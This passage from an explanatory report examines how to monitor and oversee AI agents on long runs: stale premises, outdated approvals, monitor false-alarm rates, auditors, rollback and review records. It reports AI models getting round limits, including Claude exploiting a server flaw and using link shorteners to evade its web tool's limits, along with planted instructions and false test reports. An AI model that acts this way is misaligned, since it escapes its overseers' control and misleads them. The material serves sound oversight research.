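There are reasons to be somewhat cautious about the exact numbers. The paper doesn't name the model. For GAIA, it takes the true state from the task's answer, so part of that gap may reflect unfinished work. Not all of the errors are outdated beliefs, either.

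Early signs of trouble only weakly predicted later failure. On online-shop tasks, their AUROC was 0.616 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), and task difficulty predicted failure about as well. Errors clustered, so it makes sense to check the next few steps more closely after a monitor finds one. In the household tasks, agents left wrong states with probability 0.97, but they also left successful ones with probability 0.82. A monitor may therefore flag an error that is about to disappear, or find no error shortly before one appears.

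In *CatchBench*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to measure directly how well monitors detect stale reads. They edited records of real runs so that a step relied on an earlier version of a file instead of the latest. With false alarms limited to 5%, live detectors caught only 6.1% to 12.2% of 82 such reads. The researchers don't treat this as evidence about real failures, partly because the edit left a mark that a trivial rule could find every time.

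The results on finished runs are more solid. Given the transcripts of 126 failed runs, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 identified the decisive mistake 45% to 50% of the time. The models saw at most 1,500 characters of each step, so longer excerpts might help. Still, a monitor that can't find the mistake after a run has failed is unlikely to find it reliably during the run.

A monitor does better if it reconstructs the situation before judging an action. For example, sending a campaign draft to an outside marketing platform is routine unless an earlier step put internal prices in the draft. *LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 office workflows that break a policy and 100 harmless ones that end in the same actions. When GPT-4o-mini was given only the last action, it flagged 9% of the violations. It flagged 96% when it was also given the history and records such as approvals,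 and used them to reconstruct the state of the workflow.

That gap exists partly because the researchers kept only violations that no single action reveals. The methods in between show that having the history is not enough. Fixed rules applied to the whole history left 92% of the violations unresolved, and GuardAgent, a monitor that reasons about the history, left 39%.

The records a monitor uses also have to be current. If someone withdraws an approval after the agent has read it, the transcript still shows the approval, and a monitor that relies on the transcript will treat the approval as still valid.

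### Receiving changes from the sources

If the repository notifies the monitor of commit 42 in hour 5, the monitor can compare the commit with the agent's reading of main and raise an alarm three hours before the release. To do so, it needs information showing that the release depends on main. Without a list of what the agent has read or a record of what its conclusions depend on, the monitor would have to ignore the notice or raise an alarm about every commit in the company. The alarm should also include the new value, since an alert alone often failed to correct the agents in Liu and colleagues' tests.

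Many sources don't send notices, so something has to watch them. *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on this kind of watching, but not on monitoring other agents. Its 100 tasks take place in simulated web applications. In one, the agent has to report when a code repository reaches 2,000 stars. In 20 of the tasks, the awaited event never happens, and the agent passes only if it is still watching at the end.

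The researchers gave GPT-5.4 either a tool that pauses the agent for a set time or a tool that reads the page once a second and calls the model only when something has changed.

| GPT-5.4 | Pause for a set time | Wait for a change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success, all tasks (10 minutes) | 68% | 75% |
| Event never happens | 70% | 95% |
| Watch and report | 76% | 92% |
| Act to find or respond to the event | 60% | 50% |
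| Success, all tasks (40 minutes) | 56% | 69% |
| Median cost per task (40 minutes) | $4.65 | $0.48 |

With the pause tool, the agent sometimes stopped watching even though it had recognized that the event hadn't happened. It also tended to pause for only a few seconds, which explains the cost. A monitor for a day-long run should therefore leave the waiting to ordinary code and call a model only when something changes. This helps less when the change is hidden, for example in a message that somebody has to open. Tasks that required actions like opening a message were the hardest with either tool.

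A monitor can also ask the agent what it believes. *Seeing Isn't Believing*, a 2026 study of agents in simulated environments, added questions to the agent's history, such as whether an object was inside a container, and compared the answers with the true state. Similarly, a monitor could ask the release agent whether main is still at commit 41 and check the answer against the repository.

Asking an agent about a fact that may have changed can reveal that it is relying on outdated information, but a correct answer is weaker evidence that it will act on the current fact. Chao and colleagues found that models often gave the current fact when asked directly and then acted on the old one. The question could also change what the agent does next, so it is safer to ask a copy of the agent.

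### Inspecting the result

In a study of long tasks, Wang, Bai and colleagues call the belief that a failed step worked a "false transition". The agent's own checks often miss such failures. *Blind to What They Can Fix* reports a 2026 test of programs that AI models had written with built-in checks. After the programs' surroundings changed, the checks missed 63% of failures in the video game Seaquest and 64% in a task that adjusts the capacity of an online service. A simple rule based on the observed outcome missed 7% in the game and 5% to 8% in the service task, but such a rule works only where the outcome is observable.

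Even formal tests sometimes skip this step. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) includes an audit of MedAgentBench, a test for medical agents. In 150 of the test's tasks, the agent has to take an action, such as entering an order, but the scoring program scores the action from the transcript and never reads back the resulting record.

In *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a manager sets one subtask at a time, an executor carries it out, and an auditor inspects the result with tools that can't change it. The auditor sees the executor's report but not its transcript, and the manager marks a requirement as complete only on the auditor's evidence.

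In one task, an agent without this system had to standardize a document's headings using the program LibreOffice. It edited the file directly, stopped when the headings looked right, and scored 0 because it hadn't used the required method. With the system, the agent used LibreOffice, the auditor confirmed the style of all 15 headings in the underlying file, and the score was 0.89.

With Qwen 3.7-Plus, the system raised the success rate from 51.8% to 80.7% on 114 computer tasks and used 2.3 times as many tokens. On a set of command-line tasks, the success rate rose from 69.7% to 77.2% with 24% fewer tokens. These comparisons don't isolate the auditor's effect, because the system also adds a manager and gives each executor a fresh context.

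An auditor also has to check the right thing. If the manager's subtask is "publish commit 41", the auditor will find commit 41 public and approve the work, even if that commit is out of date. The Gemini CLI agent's own check failed similarly because it looked in the wrong folder.

### How many alarms are right?

Most actions probably don't rest on a stale premise, so even a fairly accurate monitor can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions and 1% of them rest on a stale premise. If the monitor catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, it raises 575 alarms, of which 495 are false.

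| Premise | Actions | Alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stale | 100 | 80 |
| Sound | 9,900 | 495 |
| Total | 10,000 | 575 |

Only 80 of the 575 alarms are right, or about one in seven, and the monitor still misses 20 stale actions. If b is the share of actions with a stale premise, r the share of these that the monitor catches and f the share of sound actions that it wrongly flags, then:

> share of alarms that are right = br / (br + (1 − b)f)

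Catching every stale action would raise the share of flags that are correct only from 14% to 17%. Cutting the false alarm rate on other actions from 5% to 0.5% would raise that share to 62%.

The invented rates are not unusually pessimistic. In Cong and colleagues' test, GPT-4o-mini caught 96% of violations and wrongly flagged 6% of harmless workflows. If 1% of actions were violations, about one alarm in seven would again be right. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 97% but wrongly flagged 18%, so only about one of its alarms in 19 would be right. Ordinary work may produce fewer false alarms than this test, which deliberately paired violations with similar harmless workflows. The researchers' four-week audit of a company's marketing agent wrongly flagged only 2.5% of harmless actions.

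The share of a monitor's alarms that are correct depends on how common failures are, as well as on the monitor's accuracy. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) describes a lightweight monitor that flags unusual patterns in an agent's steps. It caught 71% of failures with a 5% false-alarm rate. At those rates, 93% of its alarms would be correct if half of all runs failed, but only 13% would be if 1% failed.

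Reducing false alarms usually means missing more problems. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found this trade-off in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, which tested 22 models as monitors. But false alarms can sometimes be reduced with little loss of accuracy. Sun and He's StateAuditor was almost as accurate when it only made repairs, and it rewrote far fewer sound answers.

The harm a false alarm does also depends on what it triggers. If each of the 575 alarms makes a program reread one fact, the 495 false ones do little harm, and if the rereads are reliable, a person has to look at only about 80. If every alarm interrupts a person, they will probably start to ignore the alarms. The monitoring itself can be cheap. Cong and colleagues' audit cost about $0.0028 per action, or $28 for 10,000 actions.

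### Mistake or misconduct?

An agent that publishes untested code because it doesn't know about commit 42 takes the same action as one that knows and publishes anyway. Stopping the release is right in both cases, but the longer-term remedies differ because fresher information would help only the first agent.

The best place to start is what the agent had in its context when it chose the action. If it had received no information about commit 42, it can't have knowingly ignored the commit. An ordinary log may not show what was in the context. Shah (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, points out that logs of prompts and tool calls can miss what happens when the runtime moves information, such as when a summary drops a user's constraint. A record of each summary and each write to memory would show whether the agent still had the constraint when it acted.

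Finding the news in an agent's context doesn't prove misconduct, because agents often overlook information they have been given. Investigators can rerun the decision in a safe copy of the environment with the current fact stated plainly. If the agent then holds the release, an outdated belief likely explains the original action. If it publishes in most of several reruns, fresher information would not have prevented the action.

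What the agent wrote at the time can also help. Working notes that mention commit 42 and give a reason to skip the tests point away from an honest mistake. So does a report that the tests passed on commit 42 when the tool log shows no such run, although models also make false reports by accident. The agent's later explanation is weaker evidence because it may be a guess. A pattern across many runs would be stronger evidence. Mistakes from outdated facts should sometimes cause needless delays and sometimes needless risks, so errors that nearly always remove the same restriction are suspicious.

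The agent may also have followed an instruction that someone planted in a web page or email. The monitor then has to find that instruction as well as the bad action, or the agent may read it again.

### When to roll back and when to call a person

After a correct alarm, the runtime can return the agent to an earlier point in its conversation, but this doesn't undo the agent's changes to the world. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues, 2026) bases its approach to recovery on this difference between restoring the conversation and undoing changes to the world. The paper uses "drift" for the point after which an agent's steps no longer fit any valid way of completing its task.

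| Since the drift began | Recovery |
| --- | --- |
| The agent has only read, and the cause was a one-off error | Roll back the conversation and try again |
| The agent has only read, but the cause is still there, such as a misleading document | Roll back and add a warning about the cause |
| The agent has written, and every write can be undone | Undo the writes, then roll back |
| The agent has made a write that nobody can undo | Hand over to a person |

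Their current system can't undo writes itself, so it takes a more cautious approach than the one in the table and calls a person if the agent has written anything since the drift began.

The system relies on a separate detector to notice drift and supply a suspected starting point. A small model then works backward from that point, judging whether each step fits the task and listing any writes, until it finds several good steps in a row. Another model rated the small model's judgments on a scale from 0 to 1. After training, the rating rose from 0.66 to 0.95 for judgments about whether steps fit the task, but only from 0.72 to 0.78 for judgments about which writes can be undone.

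The recovery tests used 40 tasks in simulated apps, with a planted instruction meant to divert the agent from its task. The table shows the average share of a task's goals that the agent met.

| Agent and cause | No drift | Drift, no recovery | Small trained model | Larger model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, one-off | 35.3% | 0.0% | 27.5% | 32.5% |
| GPT-4o, persistent | 42.5% | 0.0% | 35.0% | 45.0% |
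| GPT-4o-mini, persistent | 20.0% | 0.0% | 7.5% | 12.5% |

The larger model in each row is the same one that runs the agent. Recovery restored much of the lost performance with GPT-4o, but less with GPT-4o-mini, which often ignored the warning. The 45.0% is above the result without drift only by chance. These are old models. The results also probably make the method look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers left out tasks in which the system wrongly called in a person. They also didn't run an end-to-end test of recovery after a write.

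An outdated belief needs slightly different treatment from a planted instruction. If the runtime returns the release agent to hour 4, the agent's context will again show main at commit 41, which is no longer true. The runtime therefore has to supply the current value when it rolls back the agent, even if the original error was a one-off.

Calling a person after any write would also be impractical for the release agent, which edits files all day. The runtime could treat private drafts as easy to undo and call a person only for changes that other people may already have used. If the alarm comes in hour 6, the agent can correct its notes and rerun the tests. After the release, customers may have installed the new version, and a person has to decide whether to withdraw it.

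## How should people oversee runs that last hours or days?

A person who approves an action judges it right for a particular state of the world. If that state changes before the agent acts, the approval can go out of date, just as a fact can. Suppose that in hour 1 the release agent tells the team lead that the tests passed on commit 41 and asks whether it may publish, and she says yes. A colleague adds commit 42 in hour 5. In hour 8 the agent runs the publish command, which ships whatever is on the main branch, including commit 42. The agent had permission to publish, but the lead never considered that commit.

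An outdated approval is harder to detect than an outdated fact, because the agent gets 42 when it rereads main but finds the same "yes" when it rereads the lead's message. The lead may also have had reasons for approving that she never wrote down, for example that the one engineer who could fix a bad release was at work that day. So even an agent that carefully recorded its own premises would not have a complete list of hers.

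It can also be unclear what an approval covers. "Go ahead and publish" could mean commit 41 or whatever is on main when the preparations are finished. If the lead meant the latter, she may be happy to ship commit 42 but would probably expect somebody to test it first.

### Limiting what an approval covers

An approval can name a version. If the lead approves "publish commit 41", the runtime can compare versions just before the command runs, and the agent has to ask again if main has moved. An approval can also expire after a set time, or it can list its premises, such as "main is at commit 41", and expire as soon as one is no longer true. The table shows what the agent would do in hour 8 under each kind of approval.

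| Approval | Commit 42 arrives in hour 5 | Nothing changes | The engineer goes home in hour 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open-ended | Publishes untested code | Publishes | Publishes with nobody to fix it |
| Tied to commit 41 | Asks again | Publishes | Publishes with nobody to fix it |
| Expires after four hours | Asks again | Asks again needlessly | Asks again |
| Ends if main moves | Asks again, if news of the commit arrives | Publishes | Publishes with nobody to fix it |

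An approval tied to a version is the most dependable protection against commit 42, but the agent discovers the problem only in hour 8, when the lead may have left. If the approval expires when main changes, the agent can ask the lead in hour 5, which leaves three hours to run the tests and get an answer. The two kinds of approval work well together.

Only the time limit deals with the engineer's departure, because nobody had listed it as a premise. But a time limit alone is crude, because it ignores how often main changes. If main changes once every 40 hours on average, there is a 10% chance that it changes during the four hours the approval is valid, but if colleagues commit every half hour, it will almost certainly change. A time limit is best kept for circumstances that nobody thought to list.

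When an agent asks for approval again, it should also say what has changed since the last approval. If it only asks "May I publish?" in hour 8, a lead who remembers the test results from hour 1 will probably say yes again. The agent should tell her that main has moved to commit 42 since she approved the release, and that nobody has tested that commit.

### Approving by habit

Each extra request makes a person less likely to read the next one carefully. Van der Sijs and colleagues, in a 2006 review of prescribing software, found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of these alerts didn't matter for the patient, so overriding them was often right, but a doctor who dismisses alerts all day can easily dismiss an important one.

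A stricter approval rule can therefore catch fewer problems:

> share of outdated approvals caught = share that trigger a request × share of requests the person reads properly

Suppose approvals expire every hour, so every outdated approval triggers a request, but the lead properly reads only 30% of the requests. She then catches 30% of the outdated approvals. Version and premise checks might miss one outdated approval in ten but produce so few requests that she properly reads 80% of them. She would then catch 72% (90% × 80%). These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to know the real ones for agents, but the example shows why the number of requests affects safety as well as convenience.

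Approval alone also does little to improve the quality of the work, as the StateWise tests showed. A real developer would probably have approved some of the unsafe actions that the simulated one blocked.

### When nobody answers

On July 1, 2026, Anthropic released a version of Claude Code that waited only 60 seconds for the user to answer a question. After that, the agent noted that the user had stepped away and carried on using its own judgment (Alders, 2026, *Claude Code*). The release notes did not mention the change. A complaint on the project's public issue page drew 384 upvotes and 143 comments, and a new version reversed the default on July 3. Alders discloses that Claude itself did most of the research for the detailed timeline. He points out that people who run several agents can't watch them all, and that two agents might ask for input within the same minute.

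OpenAI, by contrast, halts a process flagged by a safety alert unless its staff can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

Whether an agent should proceed without an answer depends on the question. If the release agent asks which of two headings the lead prefers, it can pick one after waiting a minute and change it later. If it asks to publish, it should not go ahead unless the lead approves.

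An agent's facts get older while it waits for an answer. If it asks at 6 p.m. and the lead answers at 8 a.m., 14 hours have passed. If main changes once every 40 hours on average, there is about a 30% chance that it changed during that wait, though the true figure is probably lower overnight unless the team works across time zones. The agent therefore has to check its premises after it receives the answer, even if it checked them just before asking.

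### The overseer's own picture

Human-factors researchers call a person's grasp of a changing situation "situation awareness". Endsley's standard account from 1995 has three levels: noticing the relevant facts, understanding what they mean together, and predicting what will happen next. The team lead can fail at any of them. She may not have heard about commit 42. She may know about it but not realize that the tests no longer cover the release. Or she may understand this but not expect the agent to publish today.

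An "automation surprise" occurs when a machine does something its operators didn't expect, often because they have an outdated idea of the state it is in. In June 1995, the cable to the GPS antenna on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* came loose soon after the ship left Bermuda for Boston. The GPS unit started estimating the ship's position from its speed and heading, and indicated this only with small letters on its display. The autopilot steered by these estimates for about 34 hours while wind and current pushed the ship sideways. The ship ran aground near Nantucket, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the officers had regularly plotted the ship's position from the same GPS unit without comparing it with the ship's separate radio navigation system.

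An agent writes its progress reports from the same context it uses to make decisions, so if it wrongly believes that the main branch is at commit 41, its reports will repeat the error. An overseer is more likely to catch the error by looking at the repository once than by reading ten reports.

In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh measured how often people miss the failures of a machine they supervise. In two experiments, 40 volunteers used a simple flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. An automatic system monitored the engine gauges and dealt with most faults, and the volunteers had to catch the ones it missed. When they also had to steer and manage the fuel by hand, they caught about 33% of these faults if the system's reliability stayed constant and about 82% if it switched between high and low every ten minutes. The gap appeared after roughly 20 minutes. When watching the gauges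 was their only task, they caught nearly all of the faults whether or not the reliability varied.

The percentages come from a 1990s flight simulator and won't apply to a coding agent. But a team lead usually has other work while the agent runs, and a reliable agent gives her little reason to check on it. The experiment suggests that she would notice more in ten minutes spent only on examining the run than in a whole day with it open in a corner of her screen.

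### Permissions that outlast their purpose

A permission can stay in force long after it should have ended, because it covers many actions and nothing prompts anyone to reconsider it. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, survey 435 works related to agents that carry information from one session into the next. In one of their examples, a stored credential, such as a password, still gives an agent access long after the user meant it to lapse. In another, a months-old summary overrides fresh evidence because the memory search favors it. An agent that starts from nothing on each task avoids most of these problems, but they argue that in an agent that keeps its records, nothing prevents an expired permission from authorizing a tool call.

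Ding and colleagues propose asking several questions about every stored item, including what justifies letting it influence an action, which users and tasks may draw on it, whether anyone can revise it, and whether the system can reverse decisions that relied on it. They find that research has focused more on storing and retrieving information than on controlling or discarding it. This is a broad impression more than a measurement, because they chose and classified the works themselves and say the collection is not exhaustive.

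An agent that remembers a correction won't necessarily obey it. Ding and colleagues point out that a memory with perfect recall can still be unsafe if nothing limits what its contents may authorize. Like the models in Chao and colleagues' tests, an agent might correctly tell its user that its access to the customer database ended on Monday, yet query it on Tuesday with the password it still has. Disabling the password is safer than telling the agent not to use it. Credentials that expire after a few hours are safer still, since nobody has to remember to disable them.

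Restrictions can outlast their purpose too. If the lead bans changes to the payment code during a sale and nobody lifts the ban, the agent may refuse a useful fix a month later. This usually does less harm than acting on an outdated permission, because the lead can see the refusal and lift the ban in a minute. Permissions should therefore expire by default, and restrictions should stay until someone removes them.

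### What a reviewer needs from the record

After a bad release, a reviewer has to find out what the agent believed when it acted and what evidence it had. An ordinary log might show only that the agent ran the publish command in hour 8. A useful record would also contain:

| Record | In the release example |
| --- | --- |
| What the agent believed | Main is at commit 41 |
| Where the belief came from | A reading of the repository in hour 1 |
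| What the model could see when it acted | The hour-1 reading, and nothing about commit 42 |
| Who approved the action, and what they knew | The team lead in hour 1, after a message about the tests on commit 41 |
| What was true at the time | Main had been at commit 42 since hour 5 |

The last row has to come from the repository, because the agent can't record a change it didn't know about. Recording valid time and transaction time separately keeps the reviewer from blaming the agent for ignoring a change it hadn't yet learned about.

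The reviewer also has to know which information reached the model, because a memory system can store a fact without passing it to the model. The memory system LEDGER, for example, withholds from the model any value it has marked as disputed, even if that value is right. A reviewer who searched only the stored records would find the right value and might conclude that the agent had ignored it. In their tests, Islam and colleagues score the evidence that reaches the model separately from the model's answer. A runtime could log this kind of evidence during ordinary work.

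A user's request to forget something can remove part of this record. When a user asks LEDGER to forget which database a service runs on, it erases all the values, including past ones, and keeps only a note that it deleted them. If the agent damaged the database on day 10 and the user made the request on day 12, the memory could no longer show which value the agent had relied on. The run logs might still contain it, since LEDGER doesn't delete them, but an organization that wants to honor the request fully would have to clear those too. The organization should decide in advance which records it will keep for reviews, for how long, and who may read them.

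### What developers do about long runs

Anthropic reported in February 2026 that the median Claude Code turn, meaning a stretch of work in which the agent doesn't wait for the user, lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes, up from less than 25 minutes three months earlier. New users auto-approved all of the agent's actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. These figures are almost a year old, and the longest runs are probably much longer now.

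Most of the safeguards developers described later in 2026 are designed to stop an agent and do little to keep its beliefs current. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every research job in which a model generates output. The output stops within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job, and it also stops if the system goes down. Such a system would have helped Summer Yue, whose email agent ignored her for about three minutes, but the deletion at PocketOS took only nine seconds. In the release example, nobody would decide to stop the agent because nobody knows anything is wrong.

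Pausing a job can make an agent's beliefs go out of date. An agent that resumes after two days still has its two-day-old context, which doesn't show what has changed since. The runtime should give the agent the length of the pause and have it recheck its premises before it writes anything.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that checks for attempts to break out of a test environment. It blocks the action before the tool runs, which is early enough to prevent harm, then ends the task and alerts a person. But the classifier is designed to catch misconduct, so it could miss a mistake that looks like ordinary work, such as publishing a release from an outdated branch.

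Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have, exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, found ways to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its own web tool. The company considers the real-world impact minimal. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

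None of these four categories is about outdated facts, but they matter for the checks that protect against outdated facts. Suppose the server correctly refuses to publish commit 41 because main has moved. An agent that treats the refusal as an obstacle might look for another way to publish, and if it finds one, even a perfect check would not prevent the bad release.

Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its models requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that Microsoft wants the draft to guide model development from 2027. A release agent that followed this rule would report that it couldn't publish and leave the decision to the lead. However, the rule helps only where a check exists. If nothing compares the two commits, an agent that doesn't know about commit 42 has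 no check to work around, so the rule doesn't apply.

### The case for asking less often

Interruptions also cause mistakes. Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014) had 300 people carry out a sequence of short steps on a computer and occasionally interrupted them. Interruptions averaging 2.8 seconds doubled the rate at which people lost their place, and interruptions averaging 4.4 seconds tripled it. The lead's work differs from a laboratory task, but an agent that questions her twenty times a day could well cause errors in her other work.

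People also miss changes that a program would catch. The lead may not know about commit 42 either, in which case asking her adds a delay and perhaps a second outdated "yes". Alexey Grigorev let the DataTalks.Club deletion go ahead because he had also missed a change. Software that compares commit 41 with commit 42 before each release will do it as reliably on the thousandth release as on the first.

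This is a good argument for giving the agent more autonomy where a program can check the premises and somebody can undo the result. The lead could approve "any commit on main that passes the tests" instead of commit 41. The agent would then test commit 42 and publish it without asking her again, as long as main was still at 42 when it published. This approval lasts longer because it depends on a condition that the agent can recheck. The lead would still have to answer questions that no test can settle, such as whether the team wants a release this week. She would also rely heavily on the tests. If they don't cover the payment page, commit 42 could break it even though the agent stayed within its permission.
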